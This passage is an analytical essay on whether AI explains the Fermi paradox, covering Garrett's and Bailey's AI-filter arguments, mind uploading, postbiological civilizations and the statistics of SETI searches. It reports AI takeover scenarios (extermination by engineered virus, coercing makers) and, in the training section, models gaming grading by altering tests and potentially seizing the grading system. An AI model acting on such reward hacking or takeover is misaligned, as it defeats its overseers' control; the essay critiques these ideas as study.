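Those dates depend on the assumption that present trends will continue for centuries. By Dougan's own account, the United Nations' forecast changed within ten years from 11.2 billion people in 2100 and still rising to a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, followed by decline. Both calculations also treat people as more or less alike. If 1 percent of families had three children each, everyone else averaged 1.35, and children copied their parents, the large families' descendants would outnumber everyone else after six generations. The population would by then be about 15 percent of its original size and growing again. Children don't always copy their parents, so this might not happen. But extinction requires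 low fertility in every group for centuries, and depopulation could explain the silent sky only if it happened to nearly every intelligent species.

Burnout and depopulation also rest on opposite expectations, since Wong and Bartlett fear civilizations can't stop growing, while Dougan fears they can't stop shrinking.

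## Whether AI replaces the species that build it

According to premise 4, a species that avoids annihilation builds AI and then either merges with it or falls under its rule. Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI improves much faster than space travel, which is a reason to expect AI to bring down almost every civilization that builds it.

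### The race between AI and settlement

Garrett assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Galaxy and that they soon develop AI, then superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses its makers. Even before superintelligence arrives, rival groups will probably use AI as a weapon. Because AI makes decisions so quickly, a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps to nuclear war. AI may still depend on its makers at this stage, so such a war could destroy both.

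A superintelligence probably wouldn't depend on anyone. Living beings consume energy and take up space that it could use for computing, and it might come to treat them as a nuisance. It could then kill them quickly, for example by releasing an engineered virus.

Living on several planets would make a species safer. A disaster on one planet need not reach the others, whose inhabitants could learn from it, and remote outposts could serve as test sites for dangerous AI. But Garrett expects self-sustaining settlements to take many decades and possibly centuries, because energy and materials limit space travel. AI, which depends mostly on data and computing power, might surpass human intelligence within a few decades. He expects the same order everywhere, so a species would normally develop superintelligence while all its members still lived on one planet.

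He concludes that a technical civilization typically lasts 100 to 200 years. In an article for The Conversation, he gives a figure of less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when people could first send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive.

Garrett then puts the longer figure through the Drake equation, with the first six factors in two groups:

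N = (R × fp × ne) × (fl × fi × fc) × L ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable stars and planets (R × fp × ne) | 0.1 a year | Astronomy, fairly well established |
| Life, intelligence and technology (fl × fi × fc) | 0.1 | An optimistic assumption |
| Lifetime (L) | 100 to 200 years | The argument about AI |

The result is one or two civilizations in the whole Galaxy at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

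Only the astronomical input rests on observation. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values for the second group many orders of magnitude lower than his. If that group's value were one in a million, N would stay below one even if civilizations lasted for nearly 10 million years, so AI would not be needed to explain the silence.

Even with Garrett's optimistic inputs, we can infer little about L from the silence. If L is 10,000 years, as Drake assumed, then N is 100. Spread evenly across the Galaxy's disc, those civilizations would typically be about 4,000 light-years from their nearest neighbours. Radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, as Garrett himself says, so present searches would probably have missed all 100.

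The idea that AI comes before space settlement is also a generalization from one planet. Computers have clearly outpaced space settlement on Earth, but a species with a habitable planet nearby might have settled it before inventing computers. It is not obvious how much a second planet would help. Distance protects people from a plague or a nuclear war, but a superintelligence could send itself to another planet by radio if there were computers there to run it.

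### A second intelligent species

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, settles on AI mainly by ruling out other causes. He cites an estimate that natural disasters give humanity less than one chance in 14,000 of extinction in any year, and probably less than one in 87,000, which seems too low for a Great Filter. He argues that climate change is slow enough for a species to respond, and that nuclear weapons take rare expertise to build and humanity has already survived the Cold War. AI, by contrast, is spreading everywhere although nobody fully understands it. He gives the example of an image generator that produced a disturbing picture of a woman from a prompt with no evident connection to her.

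This is weak evidence that AI ends civilizations, and the argument by elimination depends on correctly ruling out the alternatives. Bailey rejects the idea that life rarely begins, on the grounds that Earth should be a typical planet of its kind. But people would find themselves on a planet with life no matter how rare such planets were, because of the observation selection effect.

He is better known for what he calls the "second species argument". As The Independent describes it, advanced AI could effectively behave like a second intelligent species with which humans would have to share the planet. The nearest precedent is the Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread through Europe. (Most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so even this precedent was partly a merger.)

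The Neanderthal comparison is a good reason to be wary of sharing a planet with something more intelligent, but a poor basis for predicting what would happen. Neanderthals and modern humans competed because they had a recent common ancestor and needed the same food and shelter. An AI doesn't share that ancestry, and what it competes for, if anything, depends on how people build and train it. Bailey expects future systems to be more general, to pursue goals and to control more things that matter. If he is right, the comparison will fit better as AI develops.

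### Extermination, rule and handover

An AI-dominated outcome could mean very different things for the species that built the AI. The machines might exterminate their makers, as with the engineered virus. This doesn't count as annihilation in the sense used here, because a successor of comparable intelligence remains. Or the machines might govern a species that survives, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but can't overrule them.

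People might also hand control to AI willingly, one decision after another. Ivliev traces this idea to Rudolf Albrecht, who argued in 1988 that technological knowledge can outgrow any individual's ability to understand and control it, and that humans might become passengers in systems they had created. In The Conversation, Garrett points to evidence that people already give up a good deal of power to capable systems because the systems can do useful work faster without human involvement.

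Here the rivalry in premise 2 does affect premise 4. An army that waits for an officer to approve each shot may lose to one whose machines fire without approval. Each side then has a reason to give machines more authority than it would like, for fear that the other already has. This is the same security dilemma that arises with missiles. Garrett thinks it is one reason governments are reluctant to regulate military AI.

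A species can delegate decisions to AI without being ruled by it, just as passengers depend on an autopilot that the pilot can switch off. One reasonable test of whether the species is still in control is whether it could take those decisions back. If nobody alive knew how to keep the food supply going without the machines, the species would have lost control, even if no one had ever forced it to do anything.

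The value of *b*, the share of surviving species that merge with AI or come under its rule, depends largely on what counts as AI domination. If every society that relies heavily on AI counts, *b* may well be close to 1, but premise 4 is then much less alarming than it sounds. Counting only extermination and forced rule would make the premise as alarming as it sounds, but there is no data for estimating how often either happens.

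### Where are the machines?

If AI regularly exterminated its makers, the AI would still exist, and it should be at least as good at spreading through space as they were. It needs no air or food, and can last through a voyage of thousands of years. Garrett agrees that a civilization of machines would be especially well adapted to space exploration and could spread throughout the Galaxy, and he notes that many people expect any aliens we encounter to be machines.

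His own inputs make the difficulty worse. They imply that a new civilization appears about once a century, or 50 million over the last five billion years. If each left a superintelligence behind, and one in a million of those spread across the Galaxy, 50 would have done so by now. For at least an even chance that none had, each one's chance of spreading would have to be no more than about one in 70 million. The small value of N doesn't reflect this large number of past opportunities, because N counts only civilizations transmitting at one moment.

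L raises the same problem, since machines could go on sending signals after their makers were gone. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years therefore requires the machines to stop sending signals too. AI can explain why we meet no biological aliens much more easily than why we see nobody at all.

Garrett answers that the catastrophe destroys the machines as well. The nuclear war in his argument might do this, but the engineered virus would not. If a war leaves nothing intelligent alive, the outcome is annihilation, which belongs to premise 3. Garrett can therefore use the same catastrophe to explain the empty sky or to support rule by AI, but not both.

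The machines might also destroy themselves later, through war or accident. To explain the silence, this would have to happen nearly every time, after the machines had disposed of their makers but before any had left for another star. There may not be much time between the two, because the obstacles that keep people on one planet are much less serious for computers, and companies have begun planning to put AI in orbit. Ivliev mentions a satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, with about 120 kilowatts for computing, and the company's proposal to launch up to a million of them. He cautions that these commercial plans may not work out. Still, they suggest that AI could be established in space well before people are.

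### Machines that stay at home

AI might outlive its makers but have no reason to travel, or it might never take over. Dougan expects intelligent species to dwindle through low birth rates. He thinks machines will do more and more of their work but remain tools, and will stop when the last of their makers dies because nobody will need them. His evidence is that we don't see machines colonizing the universe, as he thinks we would if they became conscious.

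Machines stop when they run out of power or spare parts, so the argument is weak where it assumes they stop when nobody needs them. A species that had dwindled to a small, elderly population would have good reason to build machines that find their own power and repair one another. Such machines might keep running for a long time after the species died out.

Consciousness also seems to be beside the point. Bacteria have spread over the whole planet without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious of anything, and a self-replicating probe might do the same on a larger scale. The silence, in any case, is evidence about machines only if somebody out there built some. If humanity is the only technological species in the Galaxy, we would see no alien machines whatever machines are capable of. (If Dougan is right about all of it, intelligent species neither merge with AI nor fall under its rule,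 and premise 4 is false.)

In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, published in Scientific American, Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest another reason why machines might not spread through space. They think human intelligence may be a brief phase before machines take over, and that the machines need not be aggressive or expansionist because natural selection will not have shaped them.

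This could be true of an AI that stays in one place and never copies itself. Once copies travel to other stars, though, small errors will accumulate, each copy will have to adapt to local materials, and messages between them will take years. Versions that spread more will become more common through natural selection. So machines that never start expanding might never acquire a drive to expand, but a few that did start could be enough to fill the Galaxy.

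### Too rational to expand

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in a Russian science newspaper that AI might keep civilizations at home by improving their judgment. As Ivliev describes the argument, a civilization eventually becomes too complex for its members to manage, so they leave more of the big decisions to AI. A rational adviser would give little weight to prestige and romance, which account for much of the appeal of a galactic empire, so the civilization would never build one.

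This is a good example of a nonviolent AI-dominated outcome. It would also explain why both the machines and their makers are absent, which Garrett's virus does not.

Ivliev accepts that AI might reject an empire, but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilization that wants to survive, or to preserve its knowledge, has a good reason to keep copies of itself around other stars, because any single planet or solar system could suffer a catastrophe. Other goals, such as studying living planets up close, would also justify sending probes. He puts the case for backups in a short formula. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe at home that would wipe out the civilization if it had no backup, *V* the value it places on its own survival and heritage, and *c* the cost of the backups. They are worth sending if

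p × V > c

Sending probes to other stars could take very few resources for a civilization with what Ivliev calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning industry beyond its home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar panels in space would produce in a day or two. There are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years, so a civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each over 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

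The formula assumes that the backups work, which makes the decision look easier than it is. Suppose a civilization would give its entire energy budget to survive, faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and can send backups for a ten-thousandth of the budget. The benefit is then worth a hundred times the energy spent. But if the backups have only one chance in a thousand of restoring what was lost, the benefit is worth a tenth of the energy spent, and the rational choice is not to send them.

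The probes could also be dangerous. Ivliev expects a careful AI to inspect them, keep the power to shut them down and limit how often they copy themselves. But an order to a probe 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive, and the probe's goals might have changed by then. An AI whose main aim was to stay in control might reasonably decide not to create distant copies that could become rivals.

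So Popov could be right about many civilizations, perhaps even most. But his explanation works only if practically all of them stay home, so a few that leave would be enough for Ivliev's objection. Different species would presumably build AI with different goals, and better reasoning would not make those goals the same.

### Expansion without being seen

The probes in Ivliev's scenario would be hard to notice because they would be small and mostly dormant, seldom communicate, and use little of the material around them. Some might carry genomes or embryos, so that life could start again elsewhere without anyone making the journey. Surveys have found no galaxy whose inhabitants use most of its starlight, but this is no evidence against expansion on such a small scale.

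Ivliev thinks it simpler to suppose that no long-lived civilization with an AI-run space industry ever arose close enough to reach us. He prefers this to the idea that the Galaxy is full of quiet machines, which would all have to stay hidden for billions of years, whoever built them. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, comes close to the quiet-machine idea when he writes that successful civilizations are in a "quiet" state, though he also discusses the possibility that none has got that far.

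If so, the silence is evidence against lasting AI takeovers being common, because an AI that had replaced its makers and survived would be an obvious candidate to develop such an industry. Ivliev's reasoning implies that long-lived AI rulers have been rare in our part of the Galaxy, either because few civilizations built them or because something usually goes wrong soon afterwards. He suspects that the hard part is a combination of aligning AI (getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend), governing technology and keeping industry running beyond the home planet.

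But the absence of probes is currently weaker evidence than he takes it to be because, as he acknowledges, searches for alien objects in the solar system are underdeveloped. Even a thousand dead 10-kilogram probes on asteroids could easily have escaped notice. People can test his proposal by searching the places he recommends, which are the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits where a small object might last for a very long time. If thorough searches there found nothing, his conclusion would be much stronger.

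### Does the silence imply domination?

The forum post *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues from the lack of visible alien civilizations that AI usually takes control. It argues that either humanity is first or something prevents civilizations like ours from having a large effect on the cosmos. Large-scale industry in space takes an enormous amount of computing. A civilization with that much computing would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) before it spread, because the economic rewards of AI come sooner than those of expansion. Judging from human history, living beings are unlikely to restrain themselves for long, so something else must restrain them, and the obvious candidate is their AI.

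It could do this by killing, persuading or forcing them. The post treats persuasion as the least likely, since everyone would have to stay persuaded for ever. Killing them would work only if the AI also chose to stay small. Coercion is therefore the most likely, because it would suit any AI that considered unlimited expansion dangerous or immoral, whatever its other aims.

One commenter on the post objects that we see no trace of large AI civilizations either, so whether AI dominates living beings is a separate question. Another replies that we would then need one explanation for why living beings stay small and another for why their AI does. A dominant AI with a lasting preference for staying small would explain both.

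That is a fair point about any one civilization, since a single ruler could keep to a policy more easily than billions of independent people. But it doesn't explain why the rulers of different planets would all choose the same policy. One AI that preferred to expand would be enough to change what we see in the sky, and the power to coerce its makers wouldn't make an AI prefer to stay small.

The argument also depends on ruling out the possibility that humanity is first. According to the post, that possibility is much harder to defend than the idea that humanity is early. But the evidence from Earth's history is compatible with intelligence being so rare that we have the Galaxy to ourselves, in which case no alien AI has ever coerced anyone. The post advises people working on AI safety to be sceptical of plans that leave humanity free, and perhaps to aim for a humane and stable form of domination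 instead. This advice is too drastic to base on the silence, because rare life would explain the silence just as well.

### The argument from training

The case for expecting an AI takeover on Earth does not depend on any of this. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI could take over. A common form of this worry is that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they may learn to game the grading.

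The problem comes from training, in which developers give a model a task, score the result and adjust the model so that whatever produced a high score becomes more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the score depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. The model could repair the program or alter the tests so that the faulty version passes. If the developers don't notice the alteration, both approaches get full marks and training reinforces both. A much more capable system that had learned to pursue scores in this way might find that the most reliable way to get a high one was to take control of the grading, along with the computers and people involved in it.

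One can accept that AI models cheat on tests and still doubt that they would seize power. Whether cheating would lead to that depends on whether the habit carries over from small tasks to large ones, whether people catch it in time, and whether better training can remove it. Researchers can study all three questions in existing AI systems, but not in a civilization 4,000 light-years away. For example, they can set traps for a model, change how they train it and see whether it cheats less.

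Christiano's warning is about how humans train particular machines, so it would be just as serious whether thriving civilizations elsewhere were common or nonexistent. Other species might train AI in much the same way, since rewarding measured results is an obvious method, and they would then face the same problem. But they might instead build AI by a quite different route, or never build it, and the behavior of models on Earth can't settle how often that happens.

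## Whether merger with machines counts as an end

Premise 4 covers both AI that displaces its makers and merger with machines. The historian of science Steven Dick (2003) made the best-known case for expecting something like merger. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, he argued that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence has evolved beyond flesh and blood.

Dick first estimated how long ago intelligent life could have appeared. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took as long to evolve elsewhere as on Earth, the first intelligent species could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our Galaxy 4 to 5 billion years ago. He then argued that technological civilizations can probably last far longer than the century or so that ours has had radio, even if they fight a nuclear war. Because culture changes much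 faster than genes, a civilization needs only thousands of years, not millions, to become something very different.

Dick based the direction of that change on what he called the Intelligence Principle. He considered the improvement of knowledge and intelligence the central driving force of culture, and concluded that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." A society that refuses the chance to become more intelligent, in his view, does so at its peril. He expected AI to matter more than genetic engineering, because the structure of the brain limits what new genes can do. On his timetable, a civilization is biological for its first century of electronic technology, a mixture of people and machines for the next nine centuries, and postbiological after that.

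Rees and Livio reach a similar conclusion in Scientific American. They argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, and that humans may already be close to the maximum, while electronic computers don't have these limits. They think machines might overtake people within a century or two and then last for billions of years.

Dick's case depends mostly on the Intelligence Principle, which is also its least supported part. He acknowledged that there is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and that he was extrapolating from current trends. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, adopts the principle but admits that we cannot predict whether an alien culture would reject a postbiological future for religious or philosophical reasons. Dick expected moral objections to lose their force over the centuries.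 He thought refusal was dangerous because a society that stays as it is may lose to one that changes. This is the rivalry described in premise 2, and a species with no rivals would face little of that pressure. A species could also satisfy the principle by building very clever tools without ever merging with them.

### The timing argument

Machines could make up most of the civilizations in existence even if few species ever turn into machines, because the machine stage may last so much longer. Suppose the biological stage of technology lasts B years, the machine stage lasts M years, and a share q of technological species make the change. If new species appear at a steady rate, the artificial share of civilizations at any moment is

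q × M / (B + q × M)

Suppose biological civilization lasts 1,000 years (B) and the artificial civilization that follows lasts 1,000,000 (M). If every species makes the change, the artificial share is 1,000,000 / 1,001,000, or 99.9 percent. If only one species in a hundred does, a hundred species produce 100,000 years of biological civilization and 1,000,000 years of artificial civilization, so the artificial share is still 91 percent. It falls to half only when one species in a thousand changes. Dick used a thousand years for the biological stage and a billion for the artificial one, with every species changing, and concluded that one civilization in a million is biological.

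The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't give the base rate that the pessimistic argument needs. A hospital might, for example, admit 100 patients a day, of whom 99 stay one night and one stays 1,000 nights. Long-stay patients would fill 91 percent of the occupied beds on a typical night, but a new patient would have a 99 percent chance of going home the next day. Astronomers who picked up an alien signal would be like visitors to the wards, and could reasonably guess that a machine had sent it. Humanity is more like the new patient. To judge its prospects, it would need to know q, which is one in a hundred in this example and unknown in reality.

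The timing argument also assumes that species which don't become machines are gone after 1,000 years. If the other 99 species instead stayed biological and lasted a million years each, the artificial share would be about 1 percent. So the argument can't show that long biological survival is rare, because it already assumes that.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) compares the two kinds of intelligence using a Drake equation with ranges of possible values instead of single guesses. In one version, the chance that detectable artificial intelligence dominates the Galaxy is 3.5 percent, against 1.5 percent for biological intelligence, and the most likely result, at 95 percent, is neither. For the whole universe, the figures are 25, 5 and 70 percent. The paper tilts the comparison toward machines by assuming that artificial intelligence spreads faster and by counting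 a case as artificial whenever machines would be detectable, even if living beings would be too.

### Three ways to become artificial

A merger differs from a replacement because the successors are continuous with the original species. It is less clear what has to continue, and it helps to look at three cases.

The first case is a species whose members replace their neurons one at a time. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes tiny devices that each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then take its place, until none of the original brain is left. If every device works perfectly, the person behaves exactly as before. Chalmers thinks the person would also stay conscious. It is hard to believe that consciousness would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced. Gradual fading is also hard to believe, because someone might then see only in black and white while sincerely insisting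 that nothing had changed.

A person could stay conscious while merging with a machine but not remain the same person. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* argues that people might survive having their brains gradually replaced, even if they couldn't survive having them scanned and copied. Similarly, a ship can outlast all its planks if the crew changes them one by one, but not if someone replaces the whole ship overnight. Weber's explanation is that a lasting object causes its own later states, and gradual replacement keeps much of this causal connection, whereas sudden replacement breaks it.

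Wiley and Koene take the opposite view in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015). As Weber reconstructs their reasoning, they imagine replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, and then speeding up until the whole brain is replaced at once. They see no plausible speed at which the person would stop surviving, so they conclude speed makes no difference. Weber replies that this would prove too much, since it would apply equally to ships and trees.

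An uploaded copy might exist alongside the original person. The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses a fictional example in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). Jake Sullivan, a man with an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. The android has his memories and believes that it is Jake, but when the scan ends he is still lying in the machine, and still ill. Schneider concludes that having the same mental pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person. If a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, then no upload would count as survival.

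If a whole species did this, the copies would be a new population living beside the old one. Suppose the originals then had no more children and died of old age. Only machines would be left, just as after gradual replacement, though no living person had turned into one. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. On that view, as Chalmers explains, an upload may count as the same person if the original brain is destroyed but not if it lives on. So whether the species had merged with its machines could depend on what happened to the originals after the scan. (Chalmers himself is unsure whether he would survive destructive uploading, and says he would hesitate before trying it.)

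In the remaining case, a species builds artificial descendants without replacing or scanning any brains, teaches them its languages, history and values, and eventually dies out. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children." Dick was willing to count them as part of humanity if we expand the definition. But in a passage Dick quotes, Moravec also described a world in which humans had been "usurped" by their artificial offspring.

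Ordinary human generations also replace one another. Everyone alive in 1800 is dead, yet humanity is not extinct. A species can therefore outlive its individual members, so an answer to Schneider's question about persons wouldn't settle whether the species had survived. Human generations are linked partly by birth and partly by upbringing, and the mind children have only the upbringing. Even the comparison with a family may not hold for long. Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* (2008) that when minds are easy to copy, words such as "parenthood" and "kin" are likely to change their meaning dramatically.

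### Whether the successors would be conscious

In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), Schneider agrees with Dick that the most intelligent aliens may be postbiological, and that the change may take only a few hundred years. But she doubts they would be conscious. Silicon might be unable to support consciousness. Even if it can, engineers might have to build it in deliberately, and they might prefer not to, for fear of being accused of keeping robot slaves. A superintelligence might also remove its own consciousness to save effort. People need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, and it would find very few tasks unfamiliar.

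She suggests that if doctors one day put chips into the parts of the brain responsible for conscious experience, they could find out whether patients lose any of it. This test would be useful for chips that work imperfectly. It would not settle Chalmers' case, because a patient whose chip imitated neurons perfectly would report normal experience whether or not any remained.

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) offer a default way to judge whether aliens and machines are conscious without a theory of consciousness. If many species in the universe build spacecraft, talk and cooperate, it would be strange luck for humans to be among the few that feel anything. We should therefore assume that such aliens are conscious unless we have a particular reason to doubt it. One such reason is that a machine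 was designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, because the imitation then explains the signs and they are no longer good evidence of experience.

How the successors were made would then matter as well as how they behave. A mind built by duplicating the working of a brain, neuron by neuron, seems more likely to be conscious than a machine trained to talk like its makers, even if the two behave identically. The doubt about consciousness is therefore greatest for the mind children.

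Rees and Livio think a great deal depends on whether the machines are conscious. They say that a future of machines without experience would be bleak, but that we should welcome the dominance of conscious machines. On their view, knowing that a merger happened isn't enough to tell whether it was a bad end.

### One history, several counts

Suppose that over 300 years, most members of a species gradually replace their neurons, while others leave artificial descendants. Biological births become rare and then stop. At the end there are ten billion artificial minds, which speak the old languages, keep the old holidays and govern themselves. How this history should be counted depends on what one thinks has to continue:

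| What has to continue | How the history counts |
|---|---|
| Living bodies of the original kind | Replacement, because the last of them has died |
| Individual minds, which can survive gradual replacement | Merger for most members |
| The society, its values and its control of its own affairs | Survival, in new bodies |

Nobody using this table needs to disagree about a single event. If ten species went through the same history, one person could record ten replacements, another ten mergers and a third ten survivals. So premise 4 could be right about what usually happens, while its gloomy conclusion depended on the decision to call a merger an end. (How far such decisions can shift an overall estimate is a separate calculation.)

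Predictions of a postbiological universe don't help choose between these descriptions. Dick's later definition, which Miletić quotes, covers biological intelligence that AI has "augmented, replaced or substituted". That is sensible for astronomers deciding what to search for, but it puts a person with a brain implant in the same category as a species that machines have wiped out.

There may be no sharp line between the biological and the artificial. Schneider points out that a brain could become superintelligent through biological enhancement alone, and that it would then be postbiological even though many people wouldn't call it AI. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses a common definition of posthumans as beings "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". Those standards could change as people do. If a merger took long enough, each generation might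 consider itself fully human, and there would be no agreed date on which the original species had ended.

### Where merged civilizations might go

Some writers think that merged civilizations would settle in places where we are unlikely to see them. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, proposed in 2006 that they would move to the cold outer regions of the Galaxy. Their reason comes from the physics of computing. The most information, in bits, that an ordinary computer can process with an amount of energy E at temperature T is

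I = E / (k × T × ln 2)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Halving the temperature doubles the computing that each unit of energy can buy. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the limit is roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. At 2.7 degrees, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills empty space, it is about 110 times higher.

Starlight keeps objects in the Galaxy warmer than that, but it weakens with distance from the crowded centre. In the outermost regions, the limit rises with the square root of the distance, so a civilization would have to move four times as far out to double it. The outskirts also have fewer exploding stars, but matter becomes scarce there, which limits how far out it is worth going. Ćirković and Bradbury expect small, efficient civilizations that resemble city-states more than empires and have no interest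 in sending us messages.

The last of Ćirković and Bradbury's eight assumptions, which they call the most controversial, is that advanced civilizations will try to process information as efficiently as possible. They argue that a civilization would want computing power whether it lived for pleasure or for achievement. But a desire for computing power is also a reason to expand. Quadrupling the distance from the centre doubles the computing from each unit of energy, and capturing the light of a second, similar star doubles the energy. A civilization that wanted as much computing as possible could do both. Ćirković and Bradbury see little benefit in scattering a civilization across the Galaxy, because signals between stars take years and the parts could not think as one. But each part could still compute by itself.

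The futurist John Smart proposes that advanced civilizations make their minds and machines ever smaller, denser and more efficient, until they end up in something like a black hole and in effect leave the universe. He recalls in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) that he presented this "transcension hypothesis" at a Royal Society conference in 2010, and he published it in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). Smart compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which follows much the same course every time. He expects radio leakage from each civilization to stop "without exception" as it begins the change. He also expects older civilizations to lie in an inner ring of the Galaxy, where astronomers should find fewer planets with signs of life.

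Two theories that both start from efficient computing make opposite predictions about where in the Galaxy civilizations will go. This suggests that even if all civilizations want to compute efficiently, that wish doesn't determine what they do.

Both theories also have trouble with exceptions. Smart allows that a few civilizations might resist transcension, but calls them developmental failures and expects them to be very rare. Hart's objection to self-destruction applies here too, since a few exceptions could be enough to fill the Galaxy. Ćirković, in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, accepts that self-reproducing probes could do this quickly. He and Bradbury support their city-state model by pointing out that human history contains countless city-states and no more than two dozen empires, but one empire would be enough to fill the Galaxy. The theories might still describe what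 most merged civilizations do, which is all that a claim about the usual outcome requires.

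## What the absence of visible aliens can show

The only observation supporting the pessimistic argument as a whole is that nobody has found any sign of another civilization. How strongly this supports it depends partly on how well people have looked.

### What the searches have covered

Astronomers with equipment like ours might detect humanity's ordinary radio emissions from about 60 light-years away, according to estimates that Sandberg and colleagues collected, though Garrett is less hopeful about this. A powerful beam, like the message the Arecibo telescope sent in 1974, might be detectable from between 100 and 4,800 light-years away, and a strong laser pulse from about 200. The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across.

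Searches that examine one star at a time are the most sensitive. In 2020 Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded radio search, reported that it had listened to 1,327 nearby stars and found no artificial signal. To see how little this rules out, suppose that a search checks K stars at random out of the Galaxy's M stars, and that N of the M have a civilization it would notice. The chance that it finds nobody is

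(1 − N/M)^K

If M is 300 billion and K is 1,000, a search would miss all of Drake's 10,000 civilizations 99.997 percent of the time. The Galaxy would need about 200 million civilizations for the search to have an even chance of finding at least one.

A search also has to cover the right frequencies, at the right time, with enough sensitivity. In 2018 Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar took all of these factors into account and compared the radio searches done by then to examining a hot tub's worth of water from Earth's oceans.

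Other astronomers look for waste heat. A civilization that captured most of its star's light would still have to get rid of the energy, so the star would look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. In 2024, Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars and picked out seven with an unexplained infrared glow. Garrett and two colleagues found radio sources close to three of the seven. In 2025 they reported that one of these sources is a distant galaxy with an active black hole, and that dust in this galaxy could explain the glow attributed to the star. A 2015 survey of 100,000 galaxies found none whose inhabitants use more than 85 percent of the starlight, but it would have missed a civilization that used 1 percent.

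Models published in 2026 also suggest that the lack of signals is unsurprising. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, simulate life arising and evolving on habitable planets and find that if Earth's timetable is typical, we should probably expect no contact. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) concludes that civilizations could last 5,000 to 100,000 years without our having noticed any. Much longer lifetimes are harder to reconcile with the silence only under optimistic assumptions about how often civilizations arise. *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) adds that detection depends on how strongly civilizations transmit and how much of the sky we have searched, as well as on how many there are.

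The absence of visitors is stronger evidence against alien civilizations than the absence of signals, if Hart and Tipler were right that settlers or probes would have had ample time to arrive. But it is evidence only against civilizations that would have spread.

### Three hypotheses and one silence

We can use Bayes' rule to work out which hypotheses the silence supports. We multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of silence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

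Suppose three hypotheses each start with a probability of one third. Silence is certain under the first two but has only a one-in-ten chance under the third, because long-lived civilizations would probably have spread or made themselves visible.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life rarely gets past microbes | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 |
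| Intelligence is common but destroys itself | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Intelligence is common and long-lived | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The absence of visible aliens is strong evidence against the third hypothesis. It doesn't favor either of the first two over the other, because it is equally likely under both, and another century without seeing aliens wouldn't change that.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that we would probably have noticed long-lived civilizations. If they mostly stay at home and our searches would mostly miss them, the chance of silence might be 0.9. The three probabilities would then be 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, and we would have learned almost nothing from the silence.

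Setting the probability of silence at 1 under the self-destruction hypothesis is generous, because it requires practically every species to destroy itself. If a few survivors would give us an even chance of seeing somebody, that probability falls to 0.5. With the third hypothesis back at 0.1, the silence now favours the idea that life rarely gets past microbes, which has a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.31 for self-destruction and 0.06 for the third hypothesis.

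### Why the silence can't support both premises

Premises 1 and 3 could both be true, but they compete to explain the silence, and an example shows how much this matters.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a nearly complete early filter exists, and an independent 50 percent chance that self-destruction is nearly universal. Either would guarantee silence, and if neither is true, the chance of silence is 10 percent. Observing silence then raises the probability of nearly universal self-destruction from 50 to about 65 percent. If biologists later proved that the early filter exists, that probability would fall back to 50 percent, because the filter alone would explain the silence.

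Anyone who accepts a strong version of premise 1 therefore needs other evidence for premise 3, such as evidence about weapons and rivalry.

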